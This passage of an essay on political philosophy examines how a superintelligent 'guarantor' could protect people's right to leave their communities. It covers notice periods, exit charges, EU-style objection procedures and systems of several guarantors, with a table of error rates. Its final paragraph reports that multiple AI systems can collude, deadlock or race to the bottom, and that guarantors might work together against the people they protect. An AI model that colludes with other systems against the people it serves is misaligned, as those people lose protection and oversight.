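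Ramsahoye wants shields to be reliably stronger than the weapons of persuasion. If they aren't, he would exclude expansionist cultures from the system, or even eliminate them. This is drastic for a design meant to let cultures flourish. It also isn't obvious whom it would cover, since missionary churches and many human rights campaigners believe that everyone should hear their message.

One partial answer is to treat people and messages differently. The valley could filter incoming messages, while the guarantor took every eighteen-year-old out for a month to see how others lived. This would protect the language somewhat during residents' childhoods, and nobody would have to decide whether to stay without having seen life elsewhere. The valley's elders would object, probably correctly, that many would come back changed.

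### Limits on leaving and on the guarantor

Other designs would keep exit as a minimum but leave communities more power than Tegmark's AI does. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) draws on consociation, a way of sharing power among the groups in a divided society, which it traces to the jurist Johannes Althusius. Each community would control matters such as education, language, religion and family, while individuals would keep a right to refuse systems that imposed the majority's moral assumptions on them. A superintelligence that followed this model could not overrule the Santa Clara Pueblo on membership or divide its land, but it could help any member who asked to leave. The model's weak point is education, because a community that controls its schools can choose not to teach children that they can leave.

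A guarantor could also let communities make exit slower or more expensive. Hope and Ludlow otherwise put the right to exit above a community's integrity, but they doubt that leaving should be entirely without friction. They ask what delay would be reasonable and consider communities that openly tell members they may leave but can't take their assets.

Notice periods seem easiest to defend when they extend a person's duties but let her leave at once. Suppose a convent requires six months' notice from a sister who is its only nurse. She could leave that evening and pay for a replacement for the six months. If she had to stay in the convent, the others would have half a year to pressure her into staying for good, and a woman escaping violence might not be safe staying even one more night.

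Exit charges could prevent the chain of departures that threatened the town's flood wall. Suppose the town has already borrowed the money for the wall. If each household pays its share of the debt before leaving, nobody else's share changes, so the departure gives nobody else a new reason to go. The charge should cover only debts the town took on before the household gave notice. If it also covered the taxes the household would have paid over the next forty years, hardly anyone could afford to leave.

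The guarantor could pay the charge for people who have no money, but the town might then borrow for an expensive council chamber and expect outsiders to cover part of the bill. Lending leavers the money, to be repaid from later earnings, would reduce this temptation because the town's own former residents would bear the cost. The charge would let a majority make leavers help pay for what it had already spent, but would not bind them to its later decisions. This would preserve a useful part of collective self-rule, but it would not help a kibbutz keep its engineers.

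Communities could also have a formal way to object to the guarantor's rules. Rost describes a European Union procedure that lets national parliaments object when a proposed law would take over something that member states could do themselves. If they cast a third of the available votes against it within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because governments did not support it. The Commission could have gone ahead despite the objections. Communities would want their objections to bind a superintelligence, but they would still have to rely on it to obey.

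There could also be several guarantors, so that people could leave one for another. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, makes a similar proposal for today's AI companies. She wants users to be able to take their accumulated history to a rival provider, because "a person who can leave is a citizen". She also favours small AI systems that serve one community and shut down on a fixed date unless its members renew them. An expiry date would give people some power over a guarantor, but a replacement would have to take over the same day to avoid leaving people without a guarantor.

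Rost allows that several superintelligences checking one another might reduce domination and make the arrangement more resilient. The benefit depends on how they share decisions. Suppose each of three guarantors refuses 10 percent of the people who should be free to go and removes 10 percent of those who should stay, such as a ten-year-old who has quarrelled with her parents. If the guarantors' mistakes are independent, the error rates are as follows.

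| Who must agree before a person leaves | Wrongly refused | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| A single guarantor | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three to agree reduces both kinds of mistake. But if the same company trained all three on the same data, they might make the same mistakes, and then three would be no better than one. People would also have to choose the rule in advance, because a community that feared losing its children would want all three to agree, while a captive would want one to be enough.

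Several guarantors might also work together against the people they protect. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that multiple AI systems can collude, deadlock or race to the bottom, and they cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating. They still prefer several actors to one, because nothing would correct a lone system whose goals were subtly wrong. They also think people must be able to take part in decisions and contest them, since an arrangement lasts only while those who live under it accept it. Guarantors that competed for communities' approval might learn to ignore communities that stop members from leaving, while guarantors that competed for individuals might encourage them to leave. Someone would have to ban both practices and enforce the ban on every guarantor.
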